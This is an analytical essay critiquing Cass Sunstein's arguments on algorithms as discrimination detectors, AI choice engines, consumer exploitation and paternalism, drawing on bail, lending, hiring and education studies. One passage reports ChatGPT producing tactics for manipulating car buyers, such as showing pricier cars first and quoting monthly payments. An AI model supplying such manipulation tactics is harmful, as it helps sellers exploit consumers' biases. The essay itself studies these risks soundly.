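# Criticisms of Cass Sunstein's views on algorithms, AI nudging and catastrophic risk

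## What does Sunstein argue, and what do his arguments have in common?

Cass R. Sunstein is an American legal scholar, the Robert Walmsley University Professor at Harvard, who writes about regulation, constitutional law and the psychology of choice. Outside law schools, he is best known for *Nudge* (2008), written with the economist Richard Thaler, about steering people's decisions without forcing them. From 2009 to 2012 he headed the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Sunstein recalled in *Nudging and Its Discontents* (2026) that the Obama administration issued more than 2,000 regulations in those years, and that the vast majority did not involve nudging. He later worked on regulatory policy at the Department of Homeland Security under President Biden. In an October 2025 interview for Conversations with Tyler, *Cass Sunstein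 on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen counted five Sunstein books from that year, including one on the limits of AI, one on manipulation and a co-authored one called *Algorithmic Harm*.

### Three arguments about AI

Since 2018 Sunstein has argued that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. An employer who turns down an applicant can give almost any reason, and a court cannot directly check whether it is the real one. With an algorithm, investigators can examine the whole decision process, provided the law requires firms to keep it open to inspection. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) stress this condition in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, writing that the benefits "do not happen automatically". Sunstein wrote the paper with the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan,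 so criticism of it applies to them as well.

Sunstein also holds that AI advisers can improve people's choices and still leave them free. He calls such an adviser a choice engine, meaning a system, now often AI-powered, that recommends or ranks options for a particular person. He set out the idea in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) and defended it on more philosophical grounds in *Liberal AI* (2026), where he appeals to autonomy and dignity as well as to benefits to people's finances and health. In both papers he concedes that self-interested actors could use choice engines to exploit people's weaknesses.

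His argument about catastrophe is older and concerns regulation in general. Officials who fear a disaster may be drawn to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called this "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in most circumstances, but described the special conditions under which it becomes attractive. The cases he had in mind included new and emerging technologies.

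### Welfare, bias and freedom of choice

The three arguments deal with courts, shops and disasters, but Sunstein reasons in much the same way in each, judging policies mainly by their effect on human welfare. He objects to maximin, for instance, because he thinks it is likely to reduce well-being.

He favours doing this by cost-benefit analysis, which means judging a rule by whether its expected gains, usually put in money, exceed its expected costs. For example, if a safety rule removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would cost $50 million, its expected gain is $50,000, and the rule passes if it costs less than that.

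What counts as a gain can depend on psychology. A behavioural bias is a systematic error in judgment or choice, such as undue optimism or neglect of the future. The publisher of Sunstein's *Imperfect Oracle* (2025) compares it to a bathroom scale that always shows people as too heavy. Fuel-economy rules save drivers money on petrol, and officials want to count those savings as a benefit. But drivers could already have saved that money by buying a thriftier car, so officials have had to explain why a rule is needed. Sunstein (2023) explains that they have answered that buyers make mistakes because they neglect the future, pay limited attention and miscalculate. The extra petrol bills are then an internality, a cost that people impose on their future selves through a poor choice. If buyers did not make these mistakes, officials could not count the savings as a benefit of the rules.

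Sunstein's arguments therefore depend heavily on psychological research on bias, and he takes its main findings as established. But the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that quick rules of thumb are more accurate than that research suggests. Sunstein admires Gigerenzer's work but thinks he overstates the case.

When people err, Sunstein's first remedy is usually a nudge, which steers them while leaving every option open and adding no material incentive. His examples include a GPS device, an allergy label, a text reminder of a doctor's appointment and automatic enrolment in a free school lunch plan. A cigarette tax is not a nudge, because it changes the price. Libertarian paternalism, the outlook behind nudges, means steering people toward what the planner judges good for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

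In *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026), Sunstein asks whether nudges, mandates and bans, or hands-off policies do most for welfare. Nudges often have the advantage where people's needs differ, because anyone the default does not suit can opt out. If all or most people make errors, the welfare case for coercion gets stronger. If they are well informed and free of bias, he sees much sense in leaving them alone. On these grounds, whether people should be free to opt out depends on facts about the population. Readers who believe that people have a right to choose badly will find this a weak protection for that right, which is one reason the appeal to autonomy in *Liberal AI* matters.

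Cost-benefit analysis also needs probabilities, which are not always available. Under risk, people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. An insurer with decades of records on house fires, for example, can estimate how many to expect next year. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, the possible outcomes are known but no one can assign probabilities to them. A regulator may be able to list the ways a new technology could go wrong and still have no basis for saying whether any of them has a one in ten or a one in a million chance of happening. No one can then do the multiplication in the accident example, and this is one of the situations in which Sunstein is prepared to consider maximin.

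### Comparing the tool with the person it replaces

Sunstein's arguments about algorithms also depend mostly on comparing a flawed tool with the flawed human practice it would replace, and asking which does less badly.

Sunstein's standard example is bail. American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial partly by predicting who will flee or commit a crime. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and two other researchers built an algorithm that makes the same prediction from data available to the judge at the hearing. Sunstein gave the results in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), a lecture on the Blog of the APA. The algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no change in crime. Both figures are estimates of what would happen if courts used the algorithm. The judges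 released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and 62.7 percent of those released were later rearrested.

Sunstein attributes much of the gap to what he calls Current Offense Bias. Judges give too much weight to the present charge, so they release dangerous people charged with minor offenses and jail safer people charged with serious ones. Judges are also noisy, meaning their decisions vary when they should not. At a book talk reported by Harvard Law School, he told the audience that their judgments at 10 a.m. on Wednesday might differ from those at 7 p.m. on Friday.

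A driver with a navigation app faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose the driver's own routes to work average 34 minutes and the app's average 30. The app occasionally leads into a traffic jam, and the driver remembers those mornings. On Sunstein's comparison, they are not reason enough to give up the app, because the driver also runs into jams without it, and it still saves four minutes a trip on average. Giving it up after one bad morning would be algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgment even where an algorithm generally does better. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) cite evidence that people forgive a human adviser's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's.

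But the driver may care about more than the four minutes. Some people enjoy finding their own way. Others want to learn the streets, or want the outcome, good or bad, to be their own doing. Sunstein and Gaffe acknowledge all of these motives, and they accept that people may get something from choosing, however the choice turns out. They suggest responding by telling people how much better the algorithm performs. This will persuade a driver who has underestimated the app, but it is less useful for one who knows about the four minutes and would still rather drive without it.

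Whether a tool performs better also depends on the goal, which its user may not have chosen. Sunstein and Gaffe discuss a study of ride-sharing drivers who disregarded an app's advice about where to look for passengers. The designers had built the app to keep the whole fleet busy, not to maximise each driver's income, so some of those who ignored it may have been right to do so.

The comparison also depends on how well the judges perform. Research on bail finds that algorithms outperform 90 percent of judges, so the other 10 percent do better than the algorithm. Sunstein and Gaffe reasonably ask whether anyone could identify those judges in time to make use of them. Comparing today's judges with today's algorithm also leaves out the possibility of improving the judges. Sunstein notes that nobody would have known about Current Offense Bias without the algorithm. Courts could now warn their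 judges about it, but the figures above do not show how much of the gap that would close.

### What he thinks AI cannot do

In *Imperfect Oracle*, Sunstein credits AI with avoiding both bias and noise, but argues that it will remain unable to make some predictions. *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024) gives as examples a coin flip, Barack Obama's election as seen from 2006, and Taylor Swift's worldwide fame as seen from 2005. Sunstein thinks AI can't predict such outcomes because too many factors feed into them and nobody has adequate data on those factors, not because the outcomes are random.

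The argument comes from Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist who held that central planners must fail because they cannot gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Sunstein thinks an AI planner would face the same problem. He told Cowen that he had always admired Hayek and the other Austrian economists but hadn't felt they were on his team, and that "now I feel I've gone to their team." But in the same conversation he rejected the main thesis of Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom*, that economic regulation of the kind Franklin Roosevelt introduced leads toward tyranny.

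An experiment with pop songs shows the mechanism most clearly. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts put 48 songs by unknown bands on a website that drew about 14,000 visitors. Half the visitors judged the songs independently. The researchers divided the other half into eight groups and showed them how often earlier visitors in their own group had downloaded each song. Almost any song could become popular or unpopular, depending on what a group's first few listeners downloaded, though the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well. If quality decided success, the eight rankings would have been much alike. Complete data on the songs would not have been enough to predict the rankings, because they also depended on early downloads that had not yet happened.

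Sunstein finds similar obstacles in romance, where much depends on mood and timing, and in revolutions, where people hide what they think of the government until others speak up. He also cites a larger test, described in The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), in which some 160 research teams applied machine learning to years of data on families with unmarried parents to try to predict how the families would fare. The article says the models did "only slightly better" than chance. But Salganik's team, which ran the original study, compared them with a simple statistical model that used a handful of variables, and found that the more elaborate methods added little.

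Some of these limits are more permanent than others. Sunstein expects algorithms to make progress on preferences that people hide, since internet searches may reveal them. He allows that AI might give accurate probability ranges for some complex outcomes, and that these ranges may narrow. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), he left open the extent to which more data will help in general. He concedes the least on the effects of social interaction.

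Much of the evidence is old by the standards of the field. The song experiment dates from 2006 and the main study of romantic attraction from 2017. This weakens the argument less than one might expect, because a stronger model still lacks facts that nobody has recorded. But human forecasters also lack data that do not exist, so the argument gives critics of algorithms only limited support. Sunstein clearly gives people the advantage only in local knowledge, which a person on the spot may have and a database may not.

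Sunstein's reservations in the Cowen interview are more legal. He said that AI has no more free speech rights of its own than a toaster does, although the people who make and use AI do have such rights. He wants the law to recognise a right not to be manipulated, starting with egregious cases such as sellers who use hard-to-find terms to take people's money.

Cowen also asked whether AI should be running trials five years from now. Sunstein found the idea "very thinkable" but said "we're not there yet". Some people believe a human judge knows things that an algorithm does not, and he thought this was perhaps "decreasingly true". Others want a human to decide even if that makes the decision no more accurate, so better predictions would not resolve their objection. When Sunstein served on a jury in Chicago, he saw jurors bring moral views to the case that had nothing to do with accuracy. He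 said an AI might also be able to track those views, but people would not like it very much, and the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees a jury in criminal trials, would not allow it.

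## Do algorithms make discrimination and exploitation easier to detect?

US civil rights law forbids disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Some statutes also forbid disparate impact, or using a neutral practice that burdens a protected group without adequate justification. A security firm that hires only fast runners, for example, will probably turn away more women than men, and it must then show that guards need the speed. Sunstein's argument about detection covers both kinds of claim and begins with how hard they are to prove when a person makes the decision.

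### Why human motives are hard to prove

An employer accused of discrimination may lie about its reasons or may not know them. Kleinberg and colleagues draw on psychological research in which people misreport the causes of their behaviour. In one series of experiments, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, yet they insisted that the others had made no difference. A manager who says that the successful applicants seemed like good workers may also be sincerely mistaken about why they were hired.

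Statistics are of limited help in showing that a particular person was discriminated against. Marianne Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and those with white-sounding names drew 50 percent more calls for interviews. The experiment is good evidence that employers discriminate, but it doesn't show why a particular firm didn't call a particular applicant. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court refused to overturn a death sentence on the basis of racial statistics about capital cases and required proof of discrimination in the case before it. Comparing applicants is also difficult. If a firm has filled a job ten times in five years and twenty qualifications might matter, it may have no two candidates similar enough to compare.

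### What an algorithm leaves behind

A firm that screens applicants with machine learning uses two algorithms. The first, a training procedure, searches records of past workers for the combination of facts that best predicts some outcome, such as sales. It produces the second, a screening rule, which scores a new applicant from the facts about them. Kleinberg and colleagues think people often confuse the two, and that this leads them to worry that the screening rule could be doing anything at all. They argue that the rule follows mechanically from human choices about the outcome, the inputs and the training, and that investigators should examine those choices.

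An employer might look up rankings of four-year colleges and ignore the two-year colleges that Black students attend at higher rates. Or a manager who felt threatened by able women might have hired only women who interviewed badly, so the firm's records make women look less capable than they are.

The choice of outcome can matter just as much. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a police department, where some officers are good at making arrests and others at building rapport with residents. Suppose that a department has eight applicants for four posts, and that a training procedure yields these invented predictions:

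| Applicant | Group | Predicted arrests per year | Predicted rapport (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 30 | 5 |
| A2 | A | 28 | 4 |
| A3 | A | 26 | 8 |
| A4 | A | 18 | 3 |
| B1 | B | 27 | 7 |
| B2 | B | 24 | 9 |
| B3 | B | 20 | 6 |
| B4 | B | 15 | 2 |

If the department ranks applicants by arrests, it hires A1, A2, A3 and B1, which is 75 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B. If it ranks them by rapport, it hires A3, B1, B2 and B3, which reverses the percentages. Neither ranking uses the applicants' group. A human recruiter might never have settled on one aim, but the department had to specify an outcome before it could train an algorithm, so a lawyer can ask why it picked arrests. If its reviews and promotions have always rewarded rapport, the department will struggle to justify that choice.

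Investigators can also change one fact in an application, such as adding a high school diploma, and see whether the screening rule's decision changes. They can train their own rule on the firm's records, and if it is much more accurate than the firm's, they have reason to suspect that the firm spoiled its rule. They can also run the training procedure on invented records in which Black workers outperform white ones. If the resulting rule still favours white applicants, someone has probably tampered with the procedure. These tests don't require investigators to predict what the algorithm will do from its code, which Kleinberg and colleagues say is mathematically impossible.

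Detecting discrimination in algorithms depends on records, so Sunstein and his co-authors want firms to store every component, including the training data, and make it available for examination and experiment. They warn that without safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Their framework also fits only systems that stay fixed long enough to inspect. Web search and online advertising systems retrain constantly on new data, and firms may not keep enough records to reconstruct them as they were on a given day.

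### Who gets to look?

Many of the people with the best reasons to inspect an algorithm can't access it. Public agencies often buy their systems from companies whose main asset is the algorithm, and Kleinberg and colleagues admit that these companies don't want to reveal how it works. A court could insist on storage and access in a particular case, but they call that an "unusual and aggressive step". On cost, they point out that Congress made firms keep records of every transaction in a $400 trillion swaps market after the 2008 crash. Chicago Booth's *How Making Algorithms Transparent Can Promote Equity*, a summary of their paper, adds that people may not trust algorithms with these decisions unless the law compels disclosure.

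These replies show that a duty to keep records is feasible, but not that governments will impose one. *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), the sequel by Sunstein and his coauthors, is blunter about current practice. It concedes that algorithms "as applied today" can increase the risk of discrimination, and again says that detection depends on changes to the law.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and that December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims against employers. But they have to find lawyers and statisticians, and keep their case going until a court makes the employer hand over evidence. Officials who don't intend to bring such cases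 have little reason to ask for training data. Sunstein's argument was always conditional, so this doesn't refute it, but its conditions look further from being met in the United States than they did in 2019.

### How much do the inputs reveal?

An investigator with the records can confirm that a firm has left race out of its data, which seems like a safeguard against discrimination. In *Big Data and Discrimination*, the legal scholar Talia Gillis and the economist Jann Spiess tested how much this achieves. They imagined a lender that learns to predict default from past borrowers. They used real mortgage applications from the Boston area, with about fifty variables for each applicant, but had to simulate the defaults. The results therefore illustrate a problem of method and don't measure discrimination by real lenders.

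In a study using Boston data, an algorithm was trained on 2,000 applicants and applied to 2,000 others. Much of the gap in predicted risk between white, Black and Hispanic applicants remained when race was removed. The gap shrank but persisted when the ten variables most closely correlated with race were also removed. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) later used the same data to show that ordinary credit information predicts a borrower's race better than zip codes, the traditional example of a stand-in for race.

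Looking at which variables the finished rule uses doesn't help much either. Gillis and Spiess drew ten samples from the same simulated population and trained a rule on each, using a method that picks out the most useful variables. The chosen variables differed considerably between samples, but the predictions for each racial group looked much the same. A lawyer who asked which variable caused the disparity could therefore get a different answer depending on the lender's sample.

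Both papers conclude that regulators should test outcomes. Before any customer received a loan, a regulator would run the lender's pricing rule on hypothetical borrowers and compare the prices each group would pay. Gillis suggests asking whether similar borrowers get similar prices, and whether the rule widens or narrows gaps compared with the lender's previous method. The regulator would have to choose the borrowers carefully, because the choice can affect the result. Gillis and Spiess applied one rule to two parts of the Boston area and found similar predictions across racial groups in the more rural part, but quite different ones in urban Suffolk County. Gillis leaves open how large a gap should count as discrimination, because people still dispute what discrimination law is for.

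Gillis disagrees with Sunstein less than the phrase "input fallacy" suggests. She argues against proposals to ban race or its proxies as inputs, or to approve inputs in advance. Kleinberg and colleagues also warn that a rule blind to race may use a correlated variable, and many of their tests consist of running the rule and examining its outputs. Gillis cites their work mostly in support, and finds it hard to imagine a decision process more opaque than a human one.

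They also agree that hiding race can backfire. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated college admissions using data on a national sample of American students. They fixed the share of admitted students with a grade average below 2.75 at 14 percent. The admitted class was 7 percent Black with a race-blind algorithm and 19 percent Black with one that used race. The race-blind predictions were wrong for many Black students because test scores and other school records predicted college grades differently for Black and white students. The sample included only 469 Black students, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The law is a bigger obstacle to using race in these algorithms, since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

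Gillis and Spiess still differ from Kleinberg and colleagues on what counts as evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues would compare the inputs a firm collects with those its competitors collect, and treat an unusual choice as possible evidence of discrimination. But if many variables can substitute for one another, two firms may collect quite different data and produce the same disparity. Gillis and Spiess have the stronger argument here, and a regulator with limited time should start with the outcomes.

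### Biased targets and unequal starting points

Suppose that investigators do get the records and find the source of a disparity. In an appendix, Kleinberg and colleagues show how the gap between two groups' average scores divides into parts. Let D stand for the gap between the groups' averages on some measure. Let f be applicants' true productivity, g the outcome the firm chose to measure, h the prediction of that outcome from the inputs the firm collected, and t the rule that training actually produced. Then, slightly simplified:

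D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

If the gaps are 4 points in f, 7 in g, 9 in h and 10 in t, the choice of outcome added three points, the inputs two and the training one. Correcting all three would still leave four points, which the authors attribute to structural disadvantage, such as worse schools. In practice nobody can calculate this exactly, because nobody observes true productivity. Productivity may also depend on how the firm treats people. Women may produce less in a hostile workplace, and an algorithm trained on that firm's records can't predict what would happen if the firm changed.

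The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that any prediction based on an unequal past will carry the inequality forward, whether a judge or a machine makes it. Ifeoma Ajunwa, who studies law and technology in the workplace, similarly argues that when employers automate hiring to remove bias, the new system can reproduce it. Mayson thinks algorithms have made an old problem easier to see, and neither argument shows that they are worse than people at detecting discrimination.

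An algorithm's ability to correct for bias depends on where the bias lies in its data. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a city in which Black and white residents commit crimes at the same rate, but half of all arrests of Black residents are false. If courts want to predict who will miss a hearing, an algorithm that uses race as an input will give arrests less weight for Black defendants, because their arrests are less informative. The example assumes that the courts record missed hearings accurately. If the courts use the algorithm to predict future arrests instead, the outcome it is trained to predict includes false arrests, and it has no accurate data with which to correct for them.

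A study of American health care partly supports both sides. Ziad Obermeyer, Mullainathan and two other researchers (2019) examined a commercial score that health systems used to select patients for extra care. The score used predicted costs as a proxy for medical need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the score underestimated how ill the Black patients were. The researchers traced the bias to the use of costs as the outcome, and showed that predicting illness directly would select many more Black patients. Their work closely resembles the kind of inquiry that Sunstein and his coauthors have in mind. But the score was already in wide use before anyone conducted such an inquiry, and predicting illness instead would not by itself have equalised spending.

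### When everyone uses the same rule

Sunstein thinks an algorithm that removes noise is an improvement because it treats people in the same position the same way. His main evidence is the bail study, whose estimated reduction in jailing would mean about 20,000 fewer people jailed in New York City each year, out of roughly 50,000. Black and Hispanic defendants, who account for nearly 90 percent of jail stays, would benefit most. The researchers could not observe whether the people judges jailed would have come to court, so the estimate depends on how accurately they inferred this.

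In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different ones built on the same data, they may all arbitrarily reject the same person. Average accuracy does not capture this problem. Suppose that five employers each reject half of all qualified applicants at random. Only about 3 percent of those applicants will be rejected by all five. If the employers then adopt one algorithm that wrongly rejects 20 percent of qualified applicants, each employer makes far fewer mistakes, but all five reject that same 20 percent.

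The objection has little force in bail hearings, the case Sunstein relies on most, because a defendant can't apply to another judge and so noise gives nobody a second chance. In hiring and lending, people do try elsewhere, so losing the second chances that noise provides is a serious harm. The proposed tests would miss it, because rerunning one firm's rule wouldn't show an investigator that its competitors were rejecting the same people.

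### Language models

Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about predictors built for a single purpose. A recruiter who pastes a résumé into a chatbot and asks whether to interview the applicant is using a general-purpose model. Nobody at the firm chose an outcome for it to predict, and it did not learn from the firm's own past workers, so two of the things investigators were supposed to inspect are missing.

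Rerunning cases with altered details still works as a test for discrimination. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks did this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), varying the race and sex that a résumé suggested. In simple tests, telling the models not to discriminate seemed to be enough to prevent bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to be highly selective, the models favoured Black and female applicants. Newer models may behave differently. But an auditor who tests a model with a bare prompt may learn little about how it behaves with an employer's own prompt. The employer would therefore need to keep its prompts and record which version of the model it used.

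### Exploiting consumers' mistakes

In *Algorithmic Harm* (2025), Sunstein and his Harvard Law School colleague Oren Bar-Gill turn from employers to sellers. They distinguish sophisticated consumers, who have enough information and use it well, from unsophisticated ones, who lack information or have behavioural biases. The labels describe how likely people are to make mistakes, not fixed types of person.

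In CHIBE's *Q&A with Dr. Cass Sunstein*, Sunstein gave the example of a hair restoration product marketed to optimists, and said he might buy it himself. Suppose the product is worth $20 to each of two customers, but one is too hopeful and would pay $60. At a single price of $40, the realist stays away and the optimist loses $20. A seller whose algorithm can tell them apart might charge the realist $19 and the optimist $59, so the realist gains $1 and the optimist loses $39. Personalised prices can also leave sophisticated customers with less benefit from what they buy, since the seller can charge each of them nearly the most they would pay. The authors still judge the practice generally beneficial in sophisticated markets, because it increases efficiency.

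Their remedies begin with better disclosure to consumers. *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets* (Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen, 2023) also calls for transparency about what sellers' algorithms do and what effects they have, using methods that help to interpret the algorithms. In some cases, it wants regulators to police the algorithms' design. The book suggests that regulators could build their own algorithms to monitor sellers' pricing. It argues that this is more manageable than it sounds because a few developers supply much of the market.

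Exploitation, however, is harder to detect than a gap in hiring. An investigator can sort applicants by sex, but a seller's data doesn't record how much each customer overrates the product. The algorithm may identify customers who will pay more without anyone at the firm knowing that those customers overrate the product. Regulators would need separate evidence of what the product is worth to the people who buy it. One of the book's most troubling examples came to light through a leaked document, which reportedly showed that Facebook could identify when young users felt stressed or anxious and that it used this information to target advertising.

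Akin Akinbusoye, an IT project manager, doubts that the book's main distinction, between sophisticated and unsophisticated consumers, is stable. In his review for CEME, *‘Algorithmic Harm’ by Oren Bar-Gill and Cass Sunstein*, he points out that an engineer, a product manager and a marketing executive all understand AI differently, and that someone may be sophisticated in one area and not in another. He adds that emergencies and windfalls affect what people buy. Bar-Gill and Sunstein can accept most of this, since their labels already refer to how likely consumers are to make mistakes. But a regulator who wants to intervene only where consumers are unsophisticated still has to identify those markets, and Akinbusoye's examples suggest that this will often be difficult.

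He also questions whether governments have the technical skill to monitor sellers' algorithms, or the political will to do so when large technology firms help fund election campaigns. This is the more damaging doubt, because the proposals depend on regulators who can keep up with the companies and are independent of them.

Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2026) replied to a set of comments on the book in the *Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies*. According to the abstract, they discuss the benefits of personalisation, the costs of forbidding it, and whether algorithms might have an unconscious. In the abstract, they also mention "some challenges, in terms of feasibility" to their preferred approaches, but do not say what those challenges are or how they would meet them.

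## Does AI that steers people but lets them opt out respect their freedom?

Sunstein wants choice engines to be advisers that know where customers go wrong and help them avoid mistakes. A seller with the same knowledge can exploit those mistakes.

### Buying a car with a choice engine

Suppose a driver is choosing between two cars. The more fuel-efficient one costs $3,000 more and will save $6,000 in petrol over its life, in today's money. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, cites a study in which car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel savings as worth only 16 to 39 cents off the price. A driver who thinks this way will value the savings at $960 to $2,340, buy the cheaper car and end up $3,000 poorer. Unless the cheaper car has other advantages that make up for it, this loss is an internality. Sunstein's main explanation is present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate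 costs and benefits.

Governments already use labels to correct this. In the United States, the label on a new car compares its five-year fuel costs with those of an average vehicle. But everyone sees the same label, and Sunstein reviews evidence that such measures can affect the wrong people. Calorie labels seem to influence people with good self-control more than those without it. Most people like receiving reports on their home energy use, but some would pay not to receive them. A measure can therefore change average behaviour as intended and still leave people worse off. Sunstein thinks AI can do better because it can treat people differently.

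A choice engine would ask a car buyer about budget, family size and interest in hybrids, among other things. It could then show only what each car would cost over five years, or it could also rank the cars as Good, Better and Best, or label one "Best For You". For pensions, an engine could pick a default plan for each worker and let them switch. What Sunstein calls a moderately paternalistic engine would put obstacles in the way of poor choices, such as extra clicks or a question asking whether the user is sure. A highly paternalistic engine would forbid those choices or make them extremely difficult. An engine could also account for harm to other people, such as by adding $100 to a car's cost for every ton of carbon it will emit.

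Not every choice engine has an opt-out. Sunstein favours freedom of choice but calls it "only a presumption", which can be overridden if present bias is widespread and internalities (the costs people impose on their future selves) are large.

### The case for liberal AI

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein starts from John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who defended free choice partly because people know their own situation better than any outsider does. AI weakens this argument because it may know more than a driver about petrol costs and the mistakes that similar drivers make. It can share this knowledge and still leave the driver free to ignore the advice. Sunstein concludes that a choice engine can correct mistakes while preserving autonomy and respecting dignity. Because people care about different things, he wants them to keep a high degree of freedom even when their choices harm their future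 selves.

Sunstein concedes that a choice engine may be crude, judging people by little more than age and income. It may also have biases, including some that language models share with people, and its makers may be trying to make money from the user. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating consumers into buying an expensive car. It suggested, among other things, showing them even more expensive cars first and quoting the monthly payment instead of the total price. He thought this "not a bad start" for anyone building a manipulative engine. He wants consumer protection law to cover choice engines, with possible limits on hidden fees and on options that are clearly worse than others.

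The philosopher Sarah Conly, by contrast, objects to letting people opt out. In *Against Autonomy* (2013) she calls for mandates and bans, which she thinks often protect people from their own errors better than nudges do. Sunstein admires the book and accepts part of its case. He points out that people already need prescriptions for some medicines, and that workplace safety rules stop workers from accepting certain risks. He even suggests that fuel economy standards could do more good than a carbon tax if buyers really are neglecting large savings.

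Sunstein stops short of Conly's support for mandates mainly because people differ and mandates are crude. This reason weakens as AI improves. A choice engine that knew which drivers needed a large car could exempt them and forbid the rest from buying one. If free choice mattered only because people know best what suits them, a good enough engine would remove the case for letting anyone opt out. Sunstein therefore needs a reason to value choice that doesn't depend on who knows more. Mill offers one, and Sunstein's critic Brendan McCord builds on it.

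### Does choosing make people better at it?

McCord's essay *Brave New Nudge* (Cosmos Institute, 2026) responds directly to *Liberal AI*. It takes up Sunstein's remark that "the words of On Liberty are epistemic, but the music is romantic." Mill also thought that people develop perception and judgment by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. A car buyer who accepts a recommendation engine's suggestion may get a better car but hasn't weighed anything. Doing this once matters little, but McCord argues that someone who does it with every important decision for ten years loses the judgment to opt out sensibly, even though they are still free to opt out.

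McCord distinguishes agency, the capacity to get what one wants, from autonomy, which he defines as deciding what to want. He thinks Sunstein measures only agency, by looking at people's outcomes and options. He also expects reliance on engines to reinforce itself, because the less people practise deliberating, the more sensible it becomes for them to defer. A manipulative engine could then easily exploit them. People who already have strong habits of deliberation would use engines as tools, while others would hand over their judgment, so the capacity for self-rule would become more unequal. He compares the result to the mild, protective power that Alexis de Tocqueville feared would keep citizens in permanent childhood.

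McCord says there is early evidence that this is happening. He cites *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024), which reports an experiment in high school mathematics. Students who practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students who had only their textbook and notes, but 17 percent worse on an exam taken without the chatbot. McCord reports both figures correctly.

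But he leaves out another group in the experiment, which used GPT Tutor, a version that included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. These students did 127 percent better during practice but, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, scored about the same as the textbook group on the exam. The tutor prevented most of the harm, so the harm depended on how the assistant worked. Sunstein could therefore still argue for engines that explain before they recommend.

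McCord's other main example is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and the tasks were randomly assigned to allow AI or not. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20 percent. McCord writes that they believed they were 24 percent faster, a gap of 43 percentage points, but this uses the forecast. The gap between their later estimate and the result was 39 points.

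That slip hardly affects his argument. A bigger problem is that the study measured how fast people worked with AI, not whether using it had made them worse at working alone. It does show that people can badly misjudge how much a tool helps them. That should worry Sunstein too, because users who can't tell whether an engine helps them have little basis for deciding when to opt out.

The finding about speed is also out of date. METR (2026), the research organisation behind the study, started a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025. It estimated that AI now saved programmers returning from the first study about 18 percent of their time and new recruits 4 percent, but both margins of error included a slowdown. METR called the results unreliable because many programmers wouldn't take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. It thought the true benefit was probably larger.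 McCord might take their refusal as a sign of dependence, but people also refuse to give up tools simply because they are useful.

Neither study provides much evidence about consumer choice. The classroom experiment shows that this kind of harm is possible, but not that choice engines cause it. Schools set mathematics problems so that students will learn to solve them, whereas most people who buy a car aren't trying to get better at choosing cars. They also buy cars so rarely that they get little practice even without a choice engine. The danger seems greater with frequent decisions about food or spending, and with decisions such as a change of career, where working out what one wants is much of the task. Researchers could test McCord's claim by giving some people a choice engine for a year, taking it away and comparing their later choices with those of people who never had one.

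### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

The engine in *Liberal AI* is meant to recommend what its users would choose if they had enough information and no behavioural biases. McCord objects to this standard because someone has to decide which of the users' wishes are biases, and he argues that the engine will do so. In his account, users follow its advice, come to like what it recommends, and experience the change as self-improvement. He calls this "constitutional drift".

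Sunstein had already answered a similar objection from the economist Robert Sugden, who argued that talk of bias and error makes sense only if people have underlying preferences that don't vary with context. Sugden thinks people have no such preferences. In *‘Come on, man!’ On errors, choice, and Hayekian behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2021) replied that someone who buys an apple thinking it is an orange, or a car for a safety feature it lacks, has made an error, and that nobody needs a theory of preferences to see this.

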